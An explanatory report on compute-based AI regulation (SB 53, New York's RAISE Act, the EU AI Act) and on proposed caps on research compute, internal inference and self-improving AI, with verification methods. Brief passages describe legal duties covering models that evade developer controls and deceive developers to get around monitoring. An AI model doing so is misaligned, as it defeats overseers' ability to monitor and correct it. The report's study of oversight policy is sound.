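Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model, 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data. It also uses 9 × 10^25 on an abandoned run, 10^26 on small experiments, and 4 × 10^25 on evaluations and AI agents that write code. Its development compute is 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU total is 1.2 × 10^26, about a third of that. The California total is 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data, just under the threshold, or 1.2 × 10^26 with it. Whether SB 53 applies to the lab could therefore depend on synthetic data generation, the one activity in the table whose status is unclear.

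### Duties that extend to internal use

A law can regulate a developer's research even if it doesn't count research compute toward its threshold. Once one model crosses the threshold, the law can require the developer to manage risks inside the company as well as risks to customers. SB 53 does this mainly for "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic both earned far more than that in 2025.

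| Law and provision | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 22757.12(a)(4) | Review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a frontier model or use it extensively internally | Large frontier developers |
| SB 53, 22757.12(a)(7) | Secure the weights of unreleased models | Large frontier developers |
| SB 53, 22757.12(a)(10) | Manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight | Large frontier developers |
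| SB 53, 22757.12(d) | Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| SB 53, 22757.13(c) | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| RAISE Act | Manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the regulator summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
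| AI Act, Article 55(1) | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and protect it from cyberattacks | Providers of models with systemic risk |

The RAISE Act requires developers to manage internal risk (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The March amendments added regular summaries to match California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

These duties cover much of the internal inference that the thresholds do not count. A large developer whose agents use a frontier model to write training code must consider the risk that the model will evade its controls. California also treats a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether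 the incident involved internal use.

But the state duties apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover all of a company's research. If a large developer gives its researchers an unreleased model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53's internal-use duties don't cover that model, even if thousands of copies are running. The statute encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to disclose or limit how much compute its research uses.

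The EU's duties also apply to individual models, but they can start earlier. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and that risk assessment must continue through development, sale and use, which would include internal use in the months before release. However, the definition printed with the EU AI Act's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

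The most natural way to reconcile the two is to look at the developer's plans. The guidelines call for notification from companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. A lab that intends to sell a model would then have duties from the start of pre-training, even if the run later fails, but a lab that trains one solely for its own research would have none. That leaves a gap where internal use matters most. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not requested technical standards for general-purpose models and was directing developers to a code of practice.

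### The case for starting with training compute

Developers can't test a model's capabilities before it exists, but they know roughly how much compute they will use to train it because they have to reserve the chips in advance. With a compute threshold, they can therefore work out early whether they are likely to have duties. The Commission adds that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. It acknowledges that this number is an imperfect proxy for capability.

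A threshold also spares companies that are unlikely to build the most capable models, which is one of SB 53's stated aims. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Research compute is hard to predict and hard to verify because it is spread over thousands of jobs, and a lab may not know until much later which of them contributed to a release.

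These arguments support using training compute to select models for closer examination, not to measure how dangerous they are. For that purpose, the small share of development compute used in final runs matters less than whether the threshold misses capable models and whether regulators can correct it when it does. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no such exception.

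### What a training threshold misses

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a capable model can fall below the EU threshold. It performed comparably to the leading closed models of its time, and its final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, largely with 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit runs. At 15% to 35% of that speed, the run would have used about 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, at most around half the threshold. This excludes the compute used to generate any training data that came from DeepSeek-R1.

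Research also lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. With the tenfold reduction that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning techniques, a model that once needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training would need 5 × 10^24, and it could fall below the EU threshold without being less capable. Such reductions make the threshold less reliable, and the compute used in the experiments behind them doesn't count toward it.

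Distillation causes a related problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that policies typically count only the compute used to train the smaller "student" model, leaving out the compute used to train its larger "teacher" and to produce the teacher's outputs for the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

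The EU guidelines only partly meet this objection. They exclude the teacher's training but count its private outputs as synthetic data, and producing those outputs can take more compute than training the student. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and producing outputs takes about 2. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student and processes every token the student is trained on, its outputs take 20 FLOP for every 6 used to train the student. A student trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would then have a total of 2.6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. It would be below California's threshold whether or not the outputs counted.

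Training thresholds also don't count the compute a developer uses to run its model. A model's training total is the same whether the developer runs ten agents or 10,000, although 10,000 can do far more research or damage. Developers can also substitute inference compute for training compute, so a model below the threshold could perform like one above it if its developer uses enough compute to run it.

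### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Duties could then cover everything a large AI developer does, including experiments, unreleased models and internal agents, and no one would have to decide which FLOP belong to which model. Distilling a model or splitting its training into several stages would not change a company's regulatory status.

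A law could base its threshold on annual spending on development compute. A threshold of $1 billion would cover OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion in 2024, and Anthropic, which spent about $4.1 billion in 2025. It would exclude MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million respectively in their reporting years. Halving or doubling the threshold would not change which of these four companies it covered, so regulators could tolerate considerable error in the estimates. They would still need rules for amortised costs, owned chips and shared parent companies, which make the published accounts hard to compare.

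SB 53 and the RAISE Act already include a company test, but it is based on revenue and applies only after a model has crossed the compute threshold. Revenue is a poor measure of research. A lab could raise billions of dollars, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and sell nothing. California would require that lab to report critical safety incidents, but not to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risks. A test based on development spending would include the lab.

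A spending test, by contrast, can miss a small company that builds a capable model cheaply, perhaps by learning from larger rivals. It could also impose duties on a large company whose AI research has little to do with frontier models, such as work on choosing advertisements. Lawmakers could limit both problems by using two triggers. A company that spends heavily on developing general-purpose models would face duties across the whole company, including for its internal use of smaller models. A training threshold would still apply to individual models from everyone else.

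## Which caps would reach research

Current laws don't limit how much compute a lab uses, but some proposals would restrict how labs use their chips. A limit could apply to a single training run, to a lab's research compute, to its internal inference or to all the compute it uses. Final runs take a small share of development compute, so two limits that look equally strict can affect research very differently.

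### How much research fits under a per-run limit

A limit on the size of each training run doesn't restrict the number of smaller runs. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, gives a sense of how many a lab can afford. At $2 an hour, it pays for 2.25 billion H100-hours, each of which performs about 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP at 20% utilisation:

2.25 billion hours × 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

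If the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP were a ban on larger runs, this budget would still cover about 160 runs just under it. If the ban were set at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, the budget would cover about 16.

OpenAI has far more chips now. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 20% utilisation, half of them would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 16 hours and 10^26 in about a week. They could also complete ten runs of 10^25 FLOP side by side in about a week.

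| Utilisation | Research compute, 2024 (FLOP) | Runs just under 10^25 | Runs just under 10^26 | Time for 10^25, half of 2025 fleet | Time for 10^26, half of 2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 × 10^26 | 40 | 4 | 65 hours | 27 days |
| 10% | 8.0 × 10^26 | 80 | 8 | 32 hours | 13 days |
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 160 | 16 | 16 hours | 6.7 days |
| 35% | 2.8 × 10^27 | 280 | 28 | 9 hours | 3.8 days |

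The calculation assumes H100s running at 16-bit precision. The 20% is a guess for a mixture of pre-training experiments and reinforcement learning. The price matters less than utilisation. At $3 an hour the total falls to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and at $1.50 it rises to 2.1 × 10^27.

A more serious problem is that Epoch AI's chip counts imply only about 1.9 billion chip-hours for all of OpenAI's uses in 2024, fewer than the 2.25 billion in this calculation. If research took the same 66% share of those 1.9 billion hours as it did of spending, the total at 20% utilisation would be 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 89 runs just under 10^25. At 5% utilisation, the same hours would allow 22 runs. All these figures measure what the budget could buy rather than what OpenAI actually ran.

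A per-run limit would restrict very few projects. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Most experiments use far less compute than that. Some of the largest jobs on Meta's research clusters used about 4,000 A100s, and a month of such a job at 35% utilisation would use about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

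A lab could adapt to the limit by training a set of specialised models just under it and sending each question to the most suitable one, or by letting a permitted model reason for longer. It could also distil the large models it already has into smaller ones. If the rule didn't count the earlier training of reused weights, a lab could stop a run just below the limit and start a "new" one from the saved weights.

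### Would a per-run limit slow research anyway?

Defenders of per-run limits can reply that research needs large runs too. A lab can't be sure an idea works at full scale without testing it there. Small tests also lose value if the law forbids the large models they were meant to improve. Labs would miss the extra gains that some innovations bring at larger scales.

This argument is right about research on models above the limit but less convincing for models below it, because the limit brings the largest permitted model closer to the size of an ordinary test. If no model may exceed 10^26 FLOP, a test using 10^25 FLOP is a tenth the size of the largest legal run. Half of OpenAI's fleet could complete more than 500 such tests a year at 20% utilisation. Labs' research would shift from giant models towards getting the most out of permitted ones.

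Their money would probably move in the same direction. In the earlier example, a lab has $100 million, and each $10 million of tests makes the final run 30% more effective. Without a cap, the lab does best with $60 million of tests and a $40 million run, for a value of 193. If a law caps the run at $10 million, the lab can spend the other $90 million on tests, which raises its research spending by half but lowers the value to 106. If the cap also made each round of tests half as useful, because the lab could no longer check its ideas at scale, the value would fall to 35. Even then, the lab would have no better use for the $90 million within development.

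Anthropic is delaying a large run without stopping research. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has moved pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, so that it has time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

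That result comes from a model that assumes research continues at nearly full speed during the delay. A delay also differs from a permanent limit, since Anthropic can still train the large model later. But if the forecast is even roughly right, the timing of one big run matters much less than whether the experiments continue.

### A treaty that adds a research ban

The first international proposals limited the compute used in each training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Despite its title, the cap applies to each system separately, so it would not limit the world's total compute.

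*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes much stricter limits. MIRI is a non-profit that considers AI far smarter than humans likely to cause human extinction. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover training runs the size of those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

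Even these limits would not by themselves restrict the total amount of research. OpenAI's 2024 research budget would pay for about 1,600 runs just under 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation. Half of its late-2025 fleet could finish one such run in 97 minutes and a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a minute.

The draft therefore adds two other controls. Governments would find the world's AI chips and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. They would also prohibit research that advances frontier AI. This includes research on better or more efficient ways to create frontier models, training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. The list comes from *Article VIII* of a version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for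 such a halt.

The chip rule would stop small groups from secretly training large models, but not from experimenting. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost six years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The same chips could run one of the SmolLM3 team's small design tests in about 16 hours, and only the research ban would cover work of that size.

Scher and colleagues consider restricting research a bad idea in normal circumstances but necessary here. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency, which is roughly the size of GPT-4.5's run. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

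Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the people with the necessary skills probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

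This part of the plan has quickly become less useful, because interviews with researchers reveal less when AI agents lead a growing share of the research, as they do at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that if labs trained AI that could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. Their draft assumes that governments act before labs train such AI.

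### Capping research compute

A research compute cap limits the total across all runs, so a lab can't avoid it by dividing its work into smaller ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose such a cap through two minimums. A lab would have to spend perhaps 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and 25% on safety research. That would leave 5% for everything that makes its models more capable, including final runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with them.

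For OpenAI in 2024, 5% of $6.8 billion would have been $340 million, less than the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5's final run alone.

One problem with the safety minimum is that research on making models safer can also make them more capable. Lifland and colleagues would require labs to publish the code and results instead of asking auditors to judge each project. A lab that used this compute to improve its products would then be using its own compute on improvements that its competitors could share. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting the minimum at about 5%, a share small enough to be harmless even if labs misused all of it, and raising it once the rules work. If labs had to reveal too much, however, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments.

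A percentage cap loosens as a lab's fleet grows. In a year, 5% of OpenAI's late-2025 fleet would supply about 760 million chip-hours, a third of what its 2024 research budget could buy. At that rate, repeating GPT-4.5's final run would take 89 days. If development normally took half of a lab's compute, a 5% cap would cut that tenfold, but a fleet that grew 4.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, would offset the cut in about 18 months. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the percentages as tests showed models improving. A fixed annual number of chip-hours would avoid the problem, though a government would have to decide whether every lab got the same number.

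The customer minimum can also give a lab a reason to waste compute. Suppose a lab uses 70 units of compute for customers and 30 for everything else. If it halves the compute it needs to answer the same requests, customer inference falls to 35 units, and the lab must cut everything else to 15 to keep the customer share at 70%. It could avoid that cut by finding more customers, but also by making its models write longer answers or by running them less efficiently.

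A lab with few customers would suffer most. Lifland and colleagues have American companies in mind, but Z.ai's accounts illustrate the effect. Z.ai spent $9 million on customer inference in the first half of 2025. Under a 70% minimum for inference, it would have had less than $4 million for everything else, about a fiftieth of what it spent on development.

Labs could also exploit the definitions. If a cap covered only research and exempted final runs, a lab could release its experimental models, however poor, and count the compute as final training. The cap has to cover all development compute, as the 5% cap does. Customer inference can also serve research. A lab could hire a contractor to generate rollouts through its public service, or train on its customers' conversations. One lab's customer inference can also become another lab's training data, as happened with MiniMax's use of Claude.

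A cap measured in FLOP would favour reinforcement learning, which performs few operations per chip-hour. A lab limited to 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year could use 2.25 billion chip-hours at 5% utilisation but only 560 million at 20%. A cap measured in chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, would be harder to exploit and easier to check.

Lifland and colleagues see timing as a deeper drawback. They expect most of the extra time from a constant percentage to come while models are still relatively weak, although a slowdown would be more valuable later, when the risks are higher. In August 2026, their preferred long-term policy was a limit on each company's risk, as judged by independent assessors. By December, Lifland was arguing for compute caps rather than rules that depend on such judgments.

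IFP, an American think tank, describes a looser version in a 2026 report. Governments would first specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a lab crossed a threshold, governments would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, new applications or safety work. IFP recommends preparing for this but doesn't recommend doing it now, and it sets no percentages.

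### Limiting what AI may do inside the lab

A limit on internal inference mainly restricts labour, because it reduces the number of AI agents that write code and run experiments but still lets people use the rest of the lab's chips. At the start of 2026, coding inference took at most 1% of OpenAI's research compute, so a limit would have directly affected almost none of that compute. The share has since grown quickly. How much losing agents would slow a lab depends on how well other inputs can replace their labour, and published estimates of that differ.

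Labs would have many ways around such a limit. Staff could use the public version of the model, or the lab could buy inference from a competitor, as Meta apparently did when its employees used Claude. A limit that included rollouts would cover much more research, but it would also restrict final training.

Another approach is to limit which models may do research, however much compute they use. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Parekh describes pacing the frontier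 as blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

None of the five principles limits the amount of compute. During the wait, a lab could run as many experiments as before on the same chips, using its previous model as the assistant. Research would slow only to the extent that the new model is better at research than the previous one.

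In a simplified example, a lab finishes a new model every 60 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the one before. A 60-day wait keeps the lab roughly one model behind, so its research runs at about 83% of the speed it would otherwise reach, and a year's progress takes about 14 months. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, the wait would halve the lab's research speed. Waiting periods therefore slow research most when AI is improving fastest, which Lifland and colleagues count as an advantage. They suggested a wait of about nine months.

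Forecasts of the effect use versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Policy | Milestone | Median or estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
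| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because labs keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind. Even these figures may overstate the delays, because Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A lab could release a series of modest upgrades to its researchers without ever triggering a wait.

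Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, exempting safety and security work. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer wholly inadequate. Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of rapid self-improvement, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

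Parekh reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. Unlike the compute limits, this directly reduces the number of people working on capability research. How much it slows that research depends on whether Claude can do their old jobs.

### Limiting all compute

A limit on all the compute a lab uses is the only cap that doesn't require anyone to sort chips by purpose, but it lets the lab choose what to cut. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, OpenAI could have met a 10% cut in its total compute spending by reducing customer inference by 38% and keeping all of its development. A 25% cut would have left $5.1 billion, enough for all of the development but only $100 million of inference.

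The table applies each design to that budget and assumes the lab protects its research as far as the rule allows. For the limit on internal inference, it also assumes such inference takes 10% of research compute.

| Rule | Final runs | Research | Customer inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Largest run halved | $0.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
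| Research compute halved | $0.5 billion | $2.25 billion | Up to $4.05 billion |
| Internal inference halved | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion, with $225 million moved from agents to experiments | $1.8 billion |
| All compute cut by a quarter | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| All compute halved | $0.5 billion | $2.9 billion | None |

Few labs would go as far as the last two rows, because customers pay for much of the research. If a lab keeps 70% of its revenue after paying for inference, it loses $3.33 in sales for every dollar of customer inference it cuts. It would probably cut inference for free users and its least profitable products first. If the same limit applied to every lab, they could also all raise prices to recover part of the loss.

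How a lab weighs sales against research depends on what it expects from research. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that they expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. A lab that believes this, and has investors willing to wait, might accept a large loss of revenue to get there first. A lab about to run out of money would cut research to protect its revenue. A limit on total compute would then reduce research, by an amount that depends on the lab's finances.

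The more of its compute a lab uses to serve customers, the more a limit on total compute can remove before research must shrink. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between customers and development, so a limit could in principle have removed about half of it without reducing development. Adding a minimum share for customers would stop a lab from protecting research this way, but it would require sorting compute by use, as a research cap does.

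The closest existing proposal is a ban on new AI data centres. IFP objects that this would slow research but also prevent people from using new AI capacity for other purposes. Labs could also still move their existing chips from serving customers to research. A limit set in H100-equivalents would count arithmetic speed, so a lab could still gain capacity for running agents by switching to chips with faster memory.

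### Can outsiders tell the uses apart?

Every cap except one on total compute requires someone to distinguish one use of a chip from another. Power use and network traffic should often reveal whether chips are pre-training a model or serving customers. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips exchanging results after each step, whereas a model that answers customers runs on many small groups of chips that need to exchange little data with one another.

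Other uses of compute are hard or impossible to tell apart because the computation is the same. Examples are a final run and an equally large experiment, or a rollout and an answer to a customer. Rollouts do leave some traces, since the chips that produce them regularly receive updated weights, but a lab could hide these traces by mixing rollouts with other work.

The table shows what each kind of evidence could plausibly reveal, based on how the workloads run and how companies keep records rather than on field trials.

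| Distinction | Chip activity | Cloud provider's records | Lab's job and billing records | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training or customer inference | Usually | Partly | Yes | Roughly |
| Final run or experiment of the same size | No | No | Only once the lab decides on release | No |
| Rollouts or customer inference | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Depends on how the lab books inference |
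| Staff use or customer use | No | No | Yes, if staff accounts are labelled | Unclear |

A meter that sorted chips only into training and inference would count most of Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning as inference. Counting it that way could undermine a treaty that restricts training but lets people keep using existing models. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference on AI governance depend crucially on whether it mainly serves outside users or becomes part of training inside the lab.

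IFP describes four technologies for checking how a data centre uses its chips:

- Meters attached to existing equipment would record signals such as power draw and infer the type of work.
- Secure hardware in the chips would confirm particular facts about how the owner uses them.
- Inspectors would rerun a small sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.
- A trusted AI system would read sensitive records, report only whether the lab had broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped.

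IFP considers none of these verification methods mature, and even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It lists identifying a workload from meter readings as a possible topic for a prize competition. Scher and colleagues likewise expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip controls.

Better technology would solve only part of the problem. Rerunning a sample can prove that a particular model produced a text, but not who wanted it or why. The purpose of a computation is usually recorded in a customer's bill, a researcher's job request or an agent's instructions.

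A minimum for customer inference is easier to verify than a maximum for research. An auditor can compare the lab's bills with customers' own records of what they bought, then estimate the chip-hours needed to serve them. It would be much harder for a lab to prove that none of its other chips were used for research. However, free users leave weaker evidence, and a lab could inflate the total by selling cheap inference to a company it controls.

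Cloud providers know who rented which chips and for how long, but no single provider sees everything a large lab does. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its main suppliers, which compete with it, may learn about its business and compute needs. Labs would therefore probably resist giving providers enough detail to sort their work by type.

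Accounts might show that a lab had broken a cap by a wide margin, but only months afterwards. Their figures are too aggregated to show that it had moved 10% of its chips to research for a few weeks.

Labs can make such moves quickly. OpenAI's reallocation of reinforcement learning chips in August 2026 took a week, and Anthropic reportedly schedules training around peak hours. Forlini reports that Anthropic has also built its own software that assigns work to chips across its cloud providers. A monthly inspection could therefore find every chip serving customers even though many had spent most nights running experiments.

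This flexibility has limits. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, and software for Amazon's chips doesn't automatically run well on Nvidia's. Anthropic says its software layer took years of significant investment, so smaller labs may find it harder to shift work. But small experiments and rollouts need fewer connections than a large pre-training run, and enforcing a research cap depends most on detecting those uses.

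For a law within one country, the practical alternative is to put auditors inside the lab. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because companies that lie to the government risk legal action. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to employees'. People in that position could check job requests against chip records every day and ask why a job listed as customer service was loading new weights every hour.

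Auditors would find it hardest to classify the work of agents. Under a waiting period, an auditor has to decide whether a model that fixed a bug in shared software was helping to build its successor. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do this with practice, and suggest dropping the exemptions for safety work if labs exploit them. International agreements would be more difficult, since neither the United States nor China could rely on the other's courts. IFP expects that, with today's technology, such agreements would require either large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.
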